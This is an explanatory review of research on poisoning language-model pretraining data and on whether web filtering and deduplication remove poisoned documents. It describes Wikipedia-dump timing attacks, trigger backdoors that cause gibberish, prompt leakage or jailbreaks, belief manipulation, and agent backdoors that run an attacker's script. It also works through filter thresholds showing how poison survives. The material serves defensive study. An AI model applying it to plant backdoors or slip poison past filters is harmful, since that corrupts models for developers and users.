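# Do web-scale pretraining filters and deduplication remove poisoned documents?

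## How web text becomes training data and how it can be poisoned

A large language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, across a very large body of text called the pretraining corpus. Most of this text comes from the public web. A current corpus contains trillions of tokens, far more than its makers could read. Anyone can publish on the web, so anyone can try to add text to a future model's training data. An attacker can write or alter a document so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. This is called data poisoning, and the document is called a poisoned document.

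Developers clean web text before training on it, discarding most of what they collect, including broken pages, spam, pornography and duplicate articles. They do this to improve their models, not to stop attackers. Researchers began studying the effects of poisoned data well before they asked whether this cleaning also stops attackers.

### One page's way into the corpus

A hypothetical blog post compares two home printers. Its page also has a navigation menu, a cookie notice, and a dozen reader comments. A page like this usually enters training data through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that is released in periodic snapshots and supplies most open pretraining corpora. The crawler requests the page and stores the HTML that the server returns.

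Text extraction then removes the menu and code and keeps the readable prose, often including the comments. Language identification predicts what language the text is in, so a team building an English corpus can drop the rest. Heuristic filters, which are fixed rules on countable features such as length, symbols or repetition, discard pages that are mostly junk. A small trained model called a quality classifier scores how closely the post resembles text that the developers chose as good. A toxicity filter, either a word list or another classifier, removes hateful, sexual or otherwise offensive text. Deduplication removes copies, so if three other sites reprinted the printer review, one version stays. Mixing sets how much of each source and topic the model will train on, and how many times.

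Teams vary the order and merge some steps. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of a family of large models, describes a pipeline that deduplicates text before applying heuristic rules. The pipeline removes offensive material at several points, with blocklists of adult sites early on and a count of "dirty words" later. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes a much smaller Turkish model, reports nearly the same steps: extraction, a language check, heuristic rules, a learned quality score, and finally deduplication.

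How much all this deletes is clearest from a model whose makers published their counts. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, started from 104 Common Crawl snapshots, spanning 2013 to 2024, which held 252.6 billion documents. Rules on web addresses, length, symbols, repetition and language cut that to 38.7 billion; the length rules alone took out 40% of the original pool. Deduplication left 9.7 billion. The team then sorted the remainder into 24 topics, dropped the lowest-scoring 40% of each by quality, and repeated the best pages up to seven times. About 3.15 billion distinct web documents contributed to the final training mix, or roughly one in eighty of those at the start. (Many of the losses were repeat captures of a text that survived in one copy, so the odds for the text itself were better than that.)

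None of these steps checks whether the printer review is true, or why somebody wrote it.

### How an outsider gets text in

For years, studies of poisoning assumed that an attacker could place documents in the training set, and examined the effects. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) identified two ways an attacker could do this. Both exploit the time between when someone looks at a web page and when someone copies it.

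One attack uses expired domains. Some datasets contain only a list of web addresses, and each user downloads the content separately. Domains often expire, and whoever buys one can serve anything at the old address to everyone who later downloads the dataset. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the person who compiled the list and the people who use it see different content. They calculated that an attacker could control at least 0.01% of the images in well-known datasets such as LAION-400M for no more than $60 a year. They also bought some of the domains, served nothing from them, and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

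That measurement applies only partly to text. The datasets were mostly pairs of images and captions, distributed as lists of URLs. Common Crawl stores the pages themselves, so buying a domain after a snapshot doesn't change the snapshot. To poison a text corpus this way, an attacker would have to control the domain when the crawler visits it.

Attackers can also poison text through Wikipedia, even though volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly. Wikipedia forbids crawling of the live site and instead publishes complete copies, known as dumps, which start on the 1st and 20th of each month for the English edition. A malicious edit that is live when the dump reaches the article stays in that dump permanently, even if an editor reverts it five minutes later. An attacker therefore only needs to know when the dump will reach the article.

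This turns out to be easy to predict. The process takes most of a day, works through the articles in a fixed order, and keeps nearly the same pace each time. Carlini and colleagues therefore used a simple estimate:

predicted time = start of this dump + (time the last dump reached the article − start of the last dump)

If the last Wikipedia dump reached an article nine hours after starting, the next one will reach it after about nine hours too. Most predictions fell within about half an hour of the best reconstruction of the true time. An attacker has to edit the article before the dump reaches it, but late enough that volunteers don't have time to revert the change. Carlini and colleagues used the record of how quickly editors revert one another's changes to estimate each article's chance of meeting both conditions, and searched for the best time to edit. They estimated that an attacker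 could modify 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. Among the other language editions they examined, the median was 8.2% and the highest 25.3%.

The 6.5% is an estimate because, for ethical reasons, Carlini and colleagues made no actual edits. They resolved uncertainties about timing against the attacker, which lowers the figure, but they ignored rate limits and account bans, which would stop anyone from vandalising hundreds of thousands of articles in a day. They said an attacker would probably not reach 6.5%. The estimate is better read as showing that a patient person could get chosen text into chosen articles. They also searched two image datasets for bought-up domains and found nobody exploiting the weakness. The one suspicious case was a speculator showing advertisements. For Wikipedia, they proposed a simple remedy, which is to hold each dump back for a day and apply the corrections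 that trusted editors make in the meantime.

Wikipedia has since become a less important target. It makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3, as Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. The copy that Ettinger and colleagues used for Olmo 3 also dates from March 2023, so no later edit could have reached the model through it. Graf and colleagues studied comment sections instead. Many sites let strangers post comments, a script can post them in bulk, and the crawler collects them along with the page. The attacker then needs neither a domain nor good timing, but can't control which pages the crawler visits or which of them the filters keep.

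### Four kinds of poison

Later work often returns to the examples of poisoned text in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), for which Zhang, Rando and colleagues designed four attacks. Three of them are backdoors, meaning the planted behaviour appears only when the input contains a chosen string, called the trigger. Each poisoned document was a short imitation of a conversation between a user and an assistant.

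In the denial-of-service attack, each poisoned document contains a user message with the trigger and an assistant reply with a different random string. A model that learns this pattern produces gibberish whenever the trigger appears. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a publisher might want this, since a trigger hidden in its articles would make them useless to a chatbot that retrieves them.

A context extraction attack trains a model to repeat the text in its context when it sees a trigger. For example, if a user asks for an alphabetical list of European countries and adds the trigger, the assistant repeats the request word for word instead of answering it. In a deployed product, the context may include a company's confidential instructions, which the attacker wants to obtain.

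The jailbreaking documents contain a harmful request, the trigger, and an assistant's compliant reply. For example, a user might ask how to poison a crowd, and the assistant offers suggestions. The attacker hopes the trigger will later make a finished chatbot comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

Belief manipulation has no trigger, so it shifts what the model asserts or prefers for every user who raises the subject. In one poisoned document, a user asks whether Citroen or Renault offers better roadside assistance, and the assistant picks Citroen. Others plant plain errors, such as the claim that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. To a reader or a filter, the Citroen document looks like ordinary consumer chat that could appear in the comments on a car blog.

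### What the poison did to the models

Zhang and colleagues then trained models from scratch on this material, which nobody had done before for attacks of this kind. They used the code of OLMo, an earlier model in the Olmo series, at five sizes from 604 million to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each run used 100 billion tokens from the original Dolma corpus, about 5% of it. In the main experiments, 0.1% of those tokens were poison, scattered at random through the data, with separate models for each attack. The attacker is assumed not to know which conversation format the finished chatbot will use, so the poisoned documents imitated the formats of five other models.

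After pretraining, the team post-trained each model to turn it from a text predictor into an assistant. They used example conversations and then pairs of better and worse answers, with no poison in either. They counted an attack as persistent if it still had a measurable effect after post-training, compared with a model never trained on the poison.

Three of the four attacks persisted. Denial of service worked almost perfectly. Poisoned models answered up to 100% of prompts with gibberish when the trigger was present, and were otherwise indistinguishable from clean models. Context extraction made models above 1 billion parameters leak more of their prompts than clean models did under a hand-written attack. Belief manipulation shifted models towards the planted answers about both products and facts, even on questions they had not seen in training. It was measured by which of two opposite answers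 the model rated as more probable, which is a less demanding test than whether a chatbot states the falsehood unprompted.

The team found no consistent sign that the jailbreaking trigger made the poisoned models less safe after post-training, though it often made them incoherent. They said the models may have been too weak to learn such a complicated pattern. That is plausible because the training runs were short. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on eight standard tests, compared with 63% for the fully trained OLMo of the same size. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether jailbreaking would fail on larger models.

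Because the denial-of-service attack had worked so well, the team repeated it with smaller and smaller amounts of poison. Its effect still persisted when 0.001% of tokens, or one in every hundred thousand, were poisoned.

Zhang and colleagues argued that an attacker could realistically poison 0.1% of the training data. Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of the tokens in OLMo's training data, and an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia, which gives a little under 0.3% of all tokens. Wikipedia's share is much smaller in the newer Olmo 3 mix, where it and its sister project Wikibooks together account for 0.04% of the tokens. Altering 6.5% of that would poison about 0.003% of the mix, which is far below the 0.1% used in the main experiments but still above the level at which denial of service persisted. An attacker who wants to poison a larger share has to use pages on the open web, which must pass the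 filters.

Zhang and colleagues inserted their poisoned documents into a corpus that others had already cleaned, so their experiment did not test whether filters would remove them. Their results concern poisoned documents that are already in the training data.

### Counting what gets through

A filter that removes nearly all poisoned documents may remove other documents at the same rate, so measuring whether it distinguishes poison requires comparing the two rates.

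The survival rate is the share of captured pages of a given kind that remain after all filtering. Relative survival is the survival rate of poisoned pages divided by that of comparable clean pages. A value of 1 means that the filters remove the same share of both, a value below 1 means that they remove a larger share of the poisoned pages, and a value above 1 means that they remove a larger share of the clean ones.

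Suppose that a crawl captures 1,000 poisoned pages and 1,000,000 comparable clean ones, so that poison makes up about 0.1% of the total. Three imaginary filters might treat them like this:

| Filter | Poisoned pages kept | Clean pages kept | Relative survival | Poison in what remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 (5%) | 50,000 (5%) | 1 | 0.1% |
| B | 400 (40%) | 800,000 (80%) | 0.5 | 0.05% |
| C | 100 (10%) | 50,000 (5%) | 2 | 0.2% |

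Filter A deletes 95% of the poisoned pages and 95% of the clean ones, so the poisoned share of the corpus is the same as in the original crawl. Filter B lets through eight times as many poisoned pages as filter A but halves their share, because it keeps a much larger fraction of the clean pages. Filter C removes 90% of the poisoned pages but doubles their share, because it removes an even larger fraction of the clean ones. This might happen if the filter selects for good prose and the attacker writes better than the average blogger.

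A high deletion rate is therefore weak evidence of protection. The Olmo 3 pipeline removed almost 99% of all captured documents for reasons unrelated to attackers, and a planted page that disappeared may have been removed for the same reasons as ordinary pages. Poisoned documents therefore need to be measured against comparable clean ones, such as a poisoned blog comment against an innocent blog comment. Comparing the poisoned comment with encyclopedia articles could make a filter that removes comments in general appear to detect poison.

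The absolute number of poisoned documents that survive also matters, because attacks may depend on a count of documents as well as a percentage. Graf and colleagues build on a finding by Souly and colleagues that about 250 poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, whatever the size of the corpus. Even filter A helps somewhat against such an attack, because the attacker must get 5,000 pages into the crawl for 250 to survive. How much of an obstacle this is depends on how easily the attacker can post them.

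## Three views of what ordinary filtering does to poison

Some people expect ordinary cleaning to remove most poison as a side effect, because most poison resembles the junk that filters already discard. Others argue that well-written poison passes, because filters measure a text's form and such a document's form is normal. Graf and colleagues hold that filters delete poisoned and clean pages at similar rates, so an attacker can make up for the losses by posting more.

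### Cleaning removes poison as a side effect

A planted page is unlikely to reach the training set, since Olmo 3's developers kept only about one in eighty of the documents they started with. Crude poison should survive less often than the average page. A page of random characters breaks the rules on symbols and word length, fails the English-language check, and does not resemble the text that a quality classifier was trained to prefer. If an attacker pastes the same page onto a thousand sites, deduplication should leave a single copy.

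The view that ordinary filtering removes poison is popular online, but it is hard to find a researcher who has defended it in print. In January 2026 the technology news site Futurism covered Poison Fountain, a project that gives website owners links to faulty computer code. The owners hide the links in their pages so that AI companies' crawlers will collect the code. Anonymous commenters replied that they could think of half a dozen trivial ways to filter it out, and that the companies would use it to improve their cleaning. Futurism's reporter thought it was not yet clear whether the companies could filter it out easily.

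Alina Oprea, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, comes closest to being a named supporter of this view. In The Economist's *Digital poisons*, she said that poison would be noticed in the closed datasets, curated and labelled by people, that developers usually use for safety-critical systems. Her claim is about data that people read, so it does not extend to web corpora, which nobody reads.

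Anthropic made a more careful case in October 2025, when it announced the finding that about 250 documents can plant a backdoor and explained why it was publishing a result that might encourage attackers. It called poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poisoned text before the defender inspects the dataset and the model trained on it. It added that the number of documents had never been the main obstacle for attackers. Their harder problem is getting text they control into a training set at all, and an attacker who could guarantee a place for one web page could always make the page longer.

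*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind the announcement, makes the same argument about who moves first, that a defender who goes looking for poison has an advantage. Neither text claims that ordinary cleaning stops poison. Souly and colleagues list data filtering among the defences that future work should explore, and Anthropic called for defences that work at scale even when the number of poisoned samples stays constant.

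The fullest version of that argument comes from face recognition. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) studies Fawkes and LowKey, two tools that make barely visible changes to people's photographs before they post them. A model trained on the altered photographs is supposed to fail to recognise the same people in unaltered ones. The "attacker" here is a private person trying to avoid surveillance. Once a company has copied a photograph, that person can no longer change the alteration, so it has to work against every model the company later trains on the photograph.

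The company acts after people have altered their photographs, and it has two good options. It can run the public tool on its own photographs and train a model on the before-and-after pairs. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did this, and their model resisted the alterations. They could also detect altered photographs with near-perfect accuracy. Alternatively, the company can wait for face recognition to improve. Fawkes appeared in July 2020, and a general improvement in face recognition published the following March made it ineffective. If people switch to a newer tool, the company can ignore their new photographs and keep using the old ones, since faces change slowly.

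Developers of language models also act last, but they have fewer advantages. They have no public tool that produces the attacker's documents on demand, and they can't ignore recent text for long because users expect a model to know about recent events. The attacker may also be satisfied with corrupting one model, whereas the owner of a photograph needs protection from all of them.

A larger difficulty is that moving last helps a developer only if the developer responds to what the attacker did. Ordinary filters are fixed rules and classifiers, and the makers of open corpora publish theirs. An attacker can download the filters, run them on a draft and post only what passes, so the attacker moves last. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues noted the same reversal in facial recognition. When people disguise their faces to fool a finished model, the developer has already committed to that model and they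 can adapt to it.

*Stronger data poisoning attacks break data sanitization defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2021) presents three attacks designed to bypass common methods of removing anomalous training examples, including detectors that compare each example with its nearest neighbours or check how badly a model fits it. By adding 3% poisoned data, the researchers raised the error rate on a spam detection dataset from 3% to 24%. The experiment shows that a filter that stops careless attackers can fail against one who planned for it. However, an outsider could hardly supply 3% of a web corpus, and spam detection is a much simpler task than language modelling.

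### Fluent poison passes because its form is normal

Zhang and colleagues made the opposing argument in the paper that described their four attacks. They expected context extraction and belief manipulation to get past most filters, because these attacks use English documents without the artefacts that filters target, such as leftover HTML. They also thought that a dedicated attacker could get around any fixed list of filters, and they asked others to test how well filters stop poison.

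If a poisoned document and a clean one have the same measurements, a filter that uses only those measurements must keep both or discard both. For example, swapping the two names in the document that recommends Citroen over Renault for roadside assistance barely changes its length, symbols, repetition or grammar. One version could be an attacker's work and the other a driver's honest opinion, and a stricter filter would affect both alike. A quality classifier that scores individual words might rate them slightly differently, but the honest version would be no more likely to get the higher score.

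This holds only for poison that has the same form as clean text, and Zhang and colleagues allowed for exceptions. They thought that toxicity filters might catch some of the jailbreaking documents, and that perplexity filters might catch the denial-of-service ones. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. If the model gives the N tokens of a text the probabilities p₁, p₂, … p_N, then

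perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A perplexity of 100 means that the model gave a typical token about a one in a hundred chance. Zhang and colleagues used this as their threshold for gibberish when they scored the poisoned models' answers, and the random characters in their denial-of-service documents should score far above it. But they warned that the effect of filtering depends heavily on where the attacker puts the text. For example, the developers of the original OLMo did not filter Wikipedia for toxicity.

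They were too quick to treat context extraction as normal text. The words are ordinary English, but the assistant's reply copies the user's request, so nearly half of each document duplicates the other half, and heuristic filters check for repetition. The attacker can't remove the repetition because it is the behaviour the model is supposed to learn. All four attacks also used the plain-text markers of chat formats. Graf and colleagues call these markers easily filterable, but a developer who isn't thinking about attackers has little reason to write a rule against them.

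The documents that Souly and colleagues used are even odder. Each has up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The best-known evidence that an attack needs few documents therefore comes from poison that a filter has a good chance of catching.

Most filters evaluate a page as a whole, so an odd passage is less conspicuous in a long page. The comments that Graf and colleagues planted averaged 37.5 words. A comment of that length under a 1,000-word article makes up less than 4% of the text, so even a strange one hardly changes the page's measurements.

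Attackers can sometimes avoid the odd form altogether. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in AI agents that run commands on a user's computer. When the trigger appeared, the agent was supposed to download and run a script from the attacker's website. The researchers compared models trained on imitation chat transcripts, in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the malicious command, with models trained on technical prose that stated the rule as a fact. In one such prose document, a programmer's note about a routine repair mentions that a certain folder now triggers the command, as if this were an installation step.

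They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters from scratch, with poison making up 0.1% of the tokens, and then post-trained them on clean data. In the more successful version, the trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on some companies' machines. They gave the agent 32 attempts at each test prompt and counted a success if it issued the command at least once. The largest model did so on 92.7% of prompts after training on the prose, which looked more normal, and on 3.2% after training on the transcripts.

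Hu and colleagues concluded that a filter would have to catch nearly every poisoned document with little evidence to identify them. Their experiment doesn't test this, because they added the poison to FineWeb, a web corpus that its makers had already filtered. The poisoned documents, roughly half a million at the 0.1% rate, also still had one pattern in common, a command pointing to the same web address. Ordinary filters don't check for this, but a developer, who can choose filters after the attacker has placed the poison, could find it by searching for commands that recur across unrelated pages.

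Graf and colleagues had less success with normal-looking text. When they removed the chat labels from planted product recommendations, the effect disappeared from their largest model after post-training, while a plain question-and-answer format left a small effect. The two results may be compatible. Hu and colleagues taught a single fixed command with a very wide variety of documents, whereas Graf and colleagues taught a preference with 40 handwritten examples for each pair of products, in models no larger than 1.3 billion parameters. Removing the unusual formatting probably weakens some attacks more than others, and varied documents may make up for the loss.

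Poison can be even harder to spot in fine-tuning, the later training on smaller sets of examples. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) planted preferences that survived all 11 data-level defences they tested.

### Filters thin poison out without recognising it

For Graf and colleagues, it matters little whether a filter could in principle tell poison from clean text. Filters delete so many pages for other reasons that some poison will always be lost and some will always get through. What an attacker needs to know is the inclusion probability, the chance that an attempted injection on a web page ends up in the final corpus. They break this down into three steps:

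P(included) = P(the page accepts the text) × P(the text survives extraction) × P(the page survives filtering)

Each factor after the first applies only to pages that passed the previous step. If the product is p, an attacker needs about n/p attempts to get n poisoned documents into the corpus. Graf and colleagues put p at a little over one in a thousand for comments. At exactly one in a thousand, 250 surviving documents would take 250,000 attempts, which would be laborious by hand but feasible with a script. A filter that lets through half as many poisoned documents doubles the number of attempts needed.

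Chance adds little uncertainty at this scale. If pages survive independently of one another, the number of survivors typically varies by about the square root of the expected number, or about 16 when 250 are expected. An attacker who made 300,000 attempts would expect 300 survivors and would almost certainly get at least 250.

Their simulations gave some support to the idea that filters don't detect poison. Pages with planted comments survived filtering at roughly the same rate as pages with their original comments. Having a language model reword the comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, did not significantly improve survival. This is discouraging for an attacker who hopes to get more pages through by tailoring comments to the filters, but it also suggests that a comment's wording has little influence on whether its page survives.

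Graf and colleagues agree with Anthropic that the hard part of an attack is getting text into the training data, but they disagree about how hard that is when a script does the posting. Graf and colleagues' estimate may overstate an attacker's chances, because they inserted comments into saved copies of pages instead of posting them on live sites, where spam protection might have blocked many. Posting hundreds of thousands of comments also gives moderators and developers more chances to notice a campaign.

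Planting more poison also doesn't help an attacker when the inclusion probability is zero. Graf and colleagues found, for example, that text in automatically placed advertisements never reached the extracted pages. A developer who removed comment sections before filtering could similarly reduce the inclusion probability of planted comments to nearly zero. The n/p calculation assumes that each page is included or excluded independently, but one change to the pipeline can affect every page at once.

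### The facts in dispute

If cleaning removes poison as a side effect, poisoned text should score worse than comparable clean text, and its relative survival should be well below 1. If the argument from form is right, relative survival should be low for gibberish and near 1 for fluent recommendations. Graf and colleagues would expect it to be close to 1 for most kinds of comments, because whether a comment survives depends on the rest of the page.

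Deduplication could remove more poison than quality filtering, because an attacker who relies on volume has to post the same message many times. But it may remove little if it compares whole pages and the message appears under thousands of different articles, or if a language model has worded each copy differently.

Another measure is the amount of poison that survives a complete pipeline, which is useful only when compared with the amount an attack needs. The figure of 250 documents comes from a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish. Hu and colleagues tried 2,500 documents with a rare string of punctuation as the trigger, and their agent issued the malicious command on only 1.4% of prompts. Attacks that shift a model's opinions may need a certain share of the corpus instead of a fixed number of documents, in which case the attacker has to post more as corpora grow.

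All of these answers could change with the pipeline. Text posted today may stay in an archive for years and pass through filters not yet written. Those filters could be better at catching poison, or developers who are running short of text could decide to discard less.

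## Whether quality filters score poisoned text lower than clean text

Quality filters measure some properties that distinguish gibberish from clean text, but almost none that distinguish fluent false text from clean text. A short comment also barely changes the measurements of a long page. Two papers that scored poisoned text got opposite results, mainly because one tested gibberish and the other tested a fluent comment.

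### What the rules count

Most current rules come from two sets. Google wrote one for C4, a corpus made from a single 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. DeepMind wrote the other for the training data of Gopher, its 2021 language model. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (*The FineWeb Datasets*, 2024) combined most of both sets for FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, and added three new rules. Ettinger and colleagues used a similar mixture for Dolma 3 and added rules about sentences. *DeGenTWeb* (2026), a study of websites filled with machine-generated text, lists the Gopher limits, and *GneissWeb* (2025), a paper on a corpus built on FineWeb, lists FineWeb's.

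| What the rule counts | A page fails if the value is | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Words on the page | under 50 or over 100,000 | Gopher |
| Average word length | under 3 or over 10 characters | Gopher |
| Hash signs and ellipses per word | over 0.10 | Gopher |
| Words that contain a letter | under 80% | Gopher |
| Different words present from *the, be, to, of, and, that, have, with* | under 2 | Gopher |
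| Characters taken up by the commonest two-word phrase | over 20% | Gopher |
| Characters in repeated ten-word runs | over 10% | Gopher |
| Curly brackets, or the dummy text "lorem ipsum" | 1 or more | C4 |
| Lines that end in punctuation | 12% or less | FineWeb |
| Characters in duplicated lines | 10% or more | FineWeb |
| Lines shorter than 30 characters | 67% or more | FineWeb |
| Sentences with many capitals or suspect phrases | 20% or more | Dolma 3 |
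| Sentences on the page | under 5 | Dolma 3 |

FineWeb and Dolma 3 also require a language classifier to give the page a score of at least 0.65 for English.

A few rules apply to single lines, so they can affect comments, which often have a line to themselves. C4 deletes any line that lacks closing punctuation, mentions JavaScript or refers to a cookie policy. The Dolma 3 pipeline deletes phrases such as "items in cart" and lines with too many digits. These rules are meant to remove leftover text from menus and web shops, and a comment written in ordinary sentences passes them.

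Some rules remove far more pages than others. *AboutMe* (2024), a study of what filters do to different kinds of website, found that Gopher's repetition limits affected 13.4% of the web pages it examined, while Gopher's limit on hash signs and ellipses affected 0.1%. Dolma 3's broader symbol rules, which also drop pages with too few letters and digits, removed 22% of the original pool. Its repetition rules removed 12.5%, its sentence rules 3.7% and its blocklist of web addresses 0.9%.

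The pipeline in *FLUX* (2026) still applies the Gopher limits and adds a rule that at least 20% of a page's words must be very common ones such as "the". The signals that the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) lists for each page include the symbol ratio, the share of brackets, the share of common words in several languages, and the entropy of the page's words, which is low when a few words make up most of the text. Another signal records whether the site belongs to a category on a public blocklist. This is the closest any of these signals comes to identifying the publisher, and it does not flag poisoned text posted on a respectable site.

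Developers choose these rules for raising models' test scores, which gives them little reason to pick ones that catch poison. To test each of more than fifty candidate filters, Penedo and colleagues trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on about 28 billion tokens, with and without the filter, and compared their scores on standard tests. C4's rule about closing punctuation gave the largest gain of any single C4 filter, but it deleted about 30% of the tokens, so they left it out and looked for rules that removed less text. The models that Zhang and colleagues poisoned with a denial-of-service attack were indistinguishable from clean models when the trigger was absent, so a rule that removed all the poisoned documents would probably have shown no benefit in such a test.

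### Three planted texts against the rules

An attacker following the recipe of Souly and colleagues would publish a page with 1,000 characters of ordinary prose, a trigger and 650 random tokens. Such a page is long enough to pass, and its prose contains "the" and "of". The random part rarely repeats a phrase, so the page passes the repetition limits more easily than many clean pages. Gopher's symbol rule counts only hash signs and ellipses, which are a small part of a model's vocabulary, so the random tokens should include few of them. Random tokens run together into strings such as "troEarlyromycin", which raise the average word length, but the prose lowers it. A rough estimate for the whole page is eight characters a word, within the limit of ten. The result of the language check is harder to predict, because most of the fragments come from English words but do not form English sentences.

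FineWeb might still drop this page because of C4's rule against curly brackets, which Google wrote to remove computer code. If one token in 200 contains such a bracket, the chance that 650 random tokens include at least one is 1 − 0.995^650, or 96%. Random characters, which Zhang and colleagues used for denial of service, should fail these rules more often than random tokens, since many of the resulting "words" contain no letters. Heuristic rules therefore catch some gibberish, but less reliably than a reader might expect.

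Rule-based quality filters cannot detect a fluent false article. For example, a travel article that gives the height of Mont Blanc as 9,806 metres instead of about 4,806 differs from the true version by one digit, and the rules treat both versions alike.

The third text is a comment under someone else's article. Graf and colleagues print a suitable example in an appendix. It is a 37-word claim that gravity does not exist in Australia and that this explains the stunts people perform there. As a separate page, it would fail two checks because it has fewer than 50 words and only two sentences. But under an article, its words and sentences count towards the totals for the whole page.

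The web pages Ettinger and colleagues had left after deduplication averaged about 840 tokens, or roughly 630 English words. The next table is based on an invented but ordinary page of that length, with the gravity comment added.

| Measure | Page alone | Page with comment | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 630 | 667 | 50 to 100,000 |
| Average word length | 4.70 | 4.69 | 3 to 10 |
| Hash signs and ellipses per word | 0.0048 | 0.0045 | up to 0.10 |
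| Words that contain a letter | 95.2% | 95.5% | at least 80% |
| Suspect sentences | 1 of 35 (2.9%) | 1 of 37 (2.7%) | under 20% |
| Lines that end in punctuation | 18 of 30 (60%) | 19 of 31 (61%) | over 12% |

Most of the figures move slightly in the page's favour, because the comment is cleaner than the menus and captions around it. The general rule for any average taken over words is

change in the page's average = comment's share of the words × (comment's average − page's average)

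Here the comment makes up 37 of the page's 667 words, or 5.5%. Whatever it contains, it therefore moves the page's average by about a twentieth of the difference between the comment and the rest of the page. A comment of 37 hashtags would raise the symbol ratio only to 0.06, and a comment with no letters in any of its words would lower the share of words with letters only to 90%.

This protection weakens on short pages. If the same 37-word comment were added to a 60-word page, it would make up 38% of the text, and an odd comment of that length could cause the filter to remove the page. A normal comment could instead help a page pass, for example by lengthening it from 40 words, which is below Gopher's minimum, to 77, which is above it. The length rules removed more of the Dolma 3 pool than any other heuristic, so many pages must be near that boundary.

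### How a classifier learns what good text looks like

Most open pipelines follow the rules with a classifier, often built with fastText, a free tool that is fast enough to score billions of pages. Developers give it two piles of documents, one of text they consider good and one of ordinary web pages. It assigns a weight to every word and, if they choose, to every short phrase. During training it goes through the documents repeatedly and adjusts the weights, so that good examples score closer to 1 and ordinary pages closer to 0. Once trained, it scores a page with N words by averaging their weights s₁ to s_N and converting the average into a number between 0 and 1:

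a = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a))

The classifier uses word order only within short phrases. Its score measures how closely a page's vocabulary resembles that of the text developers chose as good examples, so that choice largely determines which pages score high.

For GPT-3, OpenAI's examples of good text were Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had linked to. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a large comparison of ways to build a training corpus, tested such sources against a less obvious set. That set combined OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written mostly by language models, with highly rated posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. *DataComp-LM* trained the classifier on about 400,000 documents, half good examples and half a random sample of web text that had already passed heuristic rules.

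The researchers then kept the 10% of pages with the highest scores, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on them and averaged its results over 22 tests, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Pages chosen by the classifier trained on instructions and explanations gave 41.0, against 35.7 for a classifier trained on Wikipedia and 37.5 for one trained on a mixture like GPT-3's. Keeping the top 20% instead gave 38.7. The corpus that gave 41.0 is called DCLM-Baseline.

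For Dolma 3, Ettinger and colleagues used the same good examples and added UltraChat, a set of dialogues generated by a language model, and WildChat, a set of real people's exchanges with ChatGPT. Their bad examples were 30 gigabytes of ordinary filtered web text. They ranked pages within topics, so an attacker's page has to outscore only the weaker pages on the same topic.

Penedo and colleagues used a different kind of classifier to build FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb. They had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model rate sample pages for educational value from 0 to 5, then trained a smaller model to imitate the ratings. They kept pages that scored at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. A threshold of 2 would have left 5.4 trillion.

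None of these training sets labels text as true or false, or as honest or malicious. The good examples can include a wrong explanation that got many votes on Reddit, and the bad examples can include an accurate page from the random web sample. The two versions of the Mont Blanc article differ in one number, whose weight is one among several hundred. FineWeb-Edu comes closest to checking content, because a language model read the sample pages and might have marked down obvious errors. But it rated the pages on how educational they were, and the small classifier that scored the rest of the corpus learned only to predict those ratings. A clear, well-organised explanation of something false could easily score above 3.

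### Where perplexity helps

Perplexity filters are better suited to catching gibberish than heuristic rules or fastText classifiers. The filter for CC-100, an earlier web corpus, scored pages with a simple language model trained on Wikipedia and kept those with low perplexity, meaning the model predicted their text well. Perplexity filtering is still a standard baseline, and *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) compares a faster alternative against it.

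On tokens chosen at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, no model can expect to do better than a perplexity of about 50,000, because nothing in the text helps it to guess the next token. Suppose that the ordinary opening of the gibberish page has 230 tokens with a perplexity of 10. Perplexity averages over tokens on a logarithmic scale, so for the whole page

perplexity = e^((230 × ln 10 + 650 × ln 50,000) / 880) ≈ 5,400

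Almost any sensible threshold would remove this page while keeping the ordinary prose around it on the web.

A poisoned comment is much harder to catch. If an 840-token page has a perplexity of 10, adding 50 random tokens raises it only to about 16. A fluent comment of the same length that is somewhat odd for its setting, with a perplexity of 30, raises it to 10.6. Many clean pages differ from one another by more than that.

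The false height of Mont Blanc raises the article's perplexity only slightly. Suppose the scoring model has learned the height well and gives the correct first digit a probability of 0.9 and the wrong one 0.0001. The error then adds ln(9,000), or 9.1, to the article's total surprisal. Spread over 840 tokens, this raises the perplexity from 10 to 10.1. The small models used for filtering probably would not have learned the height. The one tested in *DataComp-LM* had 154 million parameters and was trained on Wikipedia, books and academic papers.

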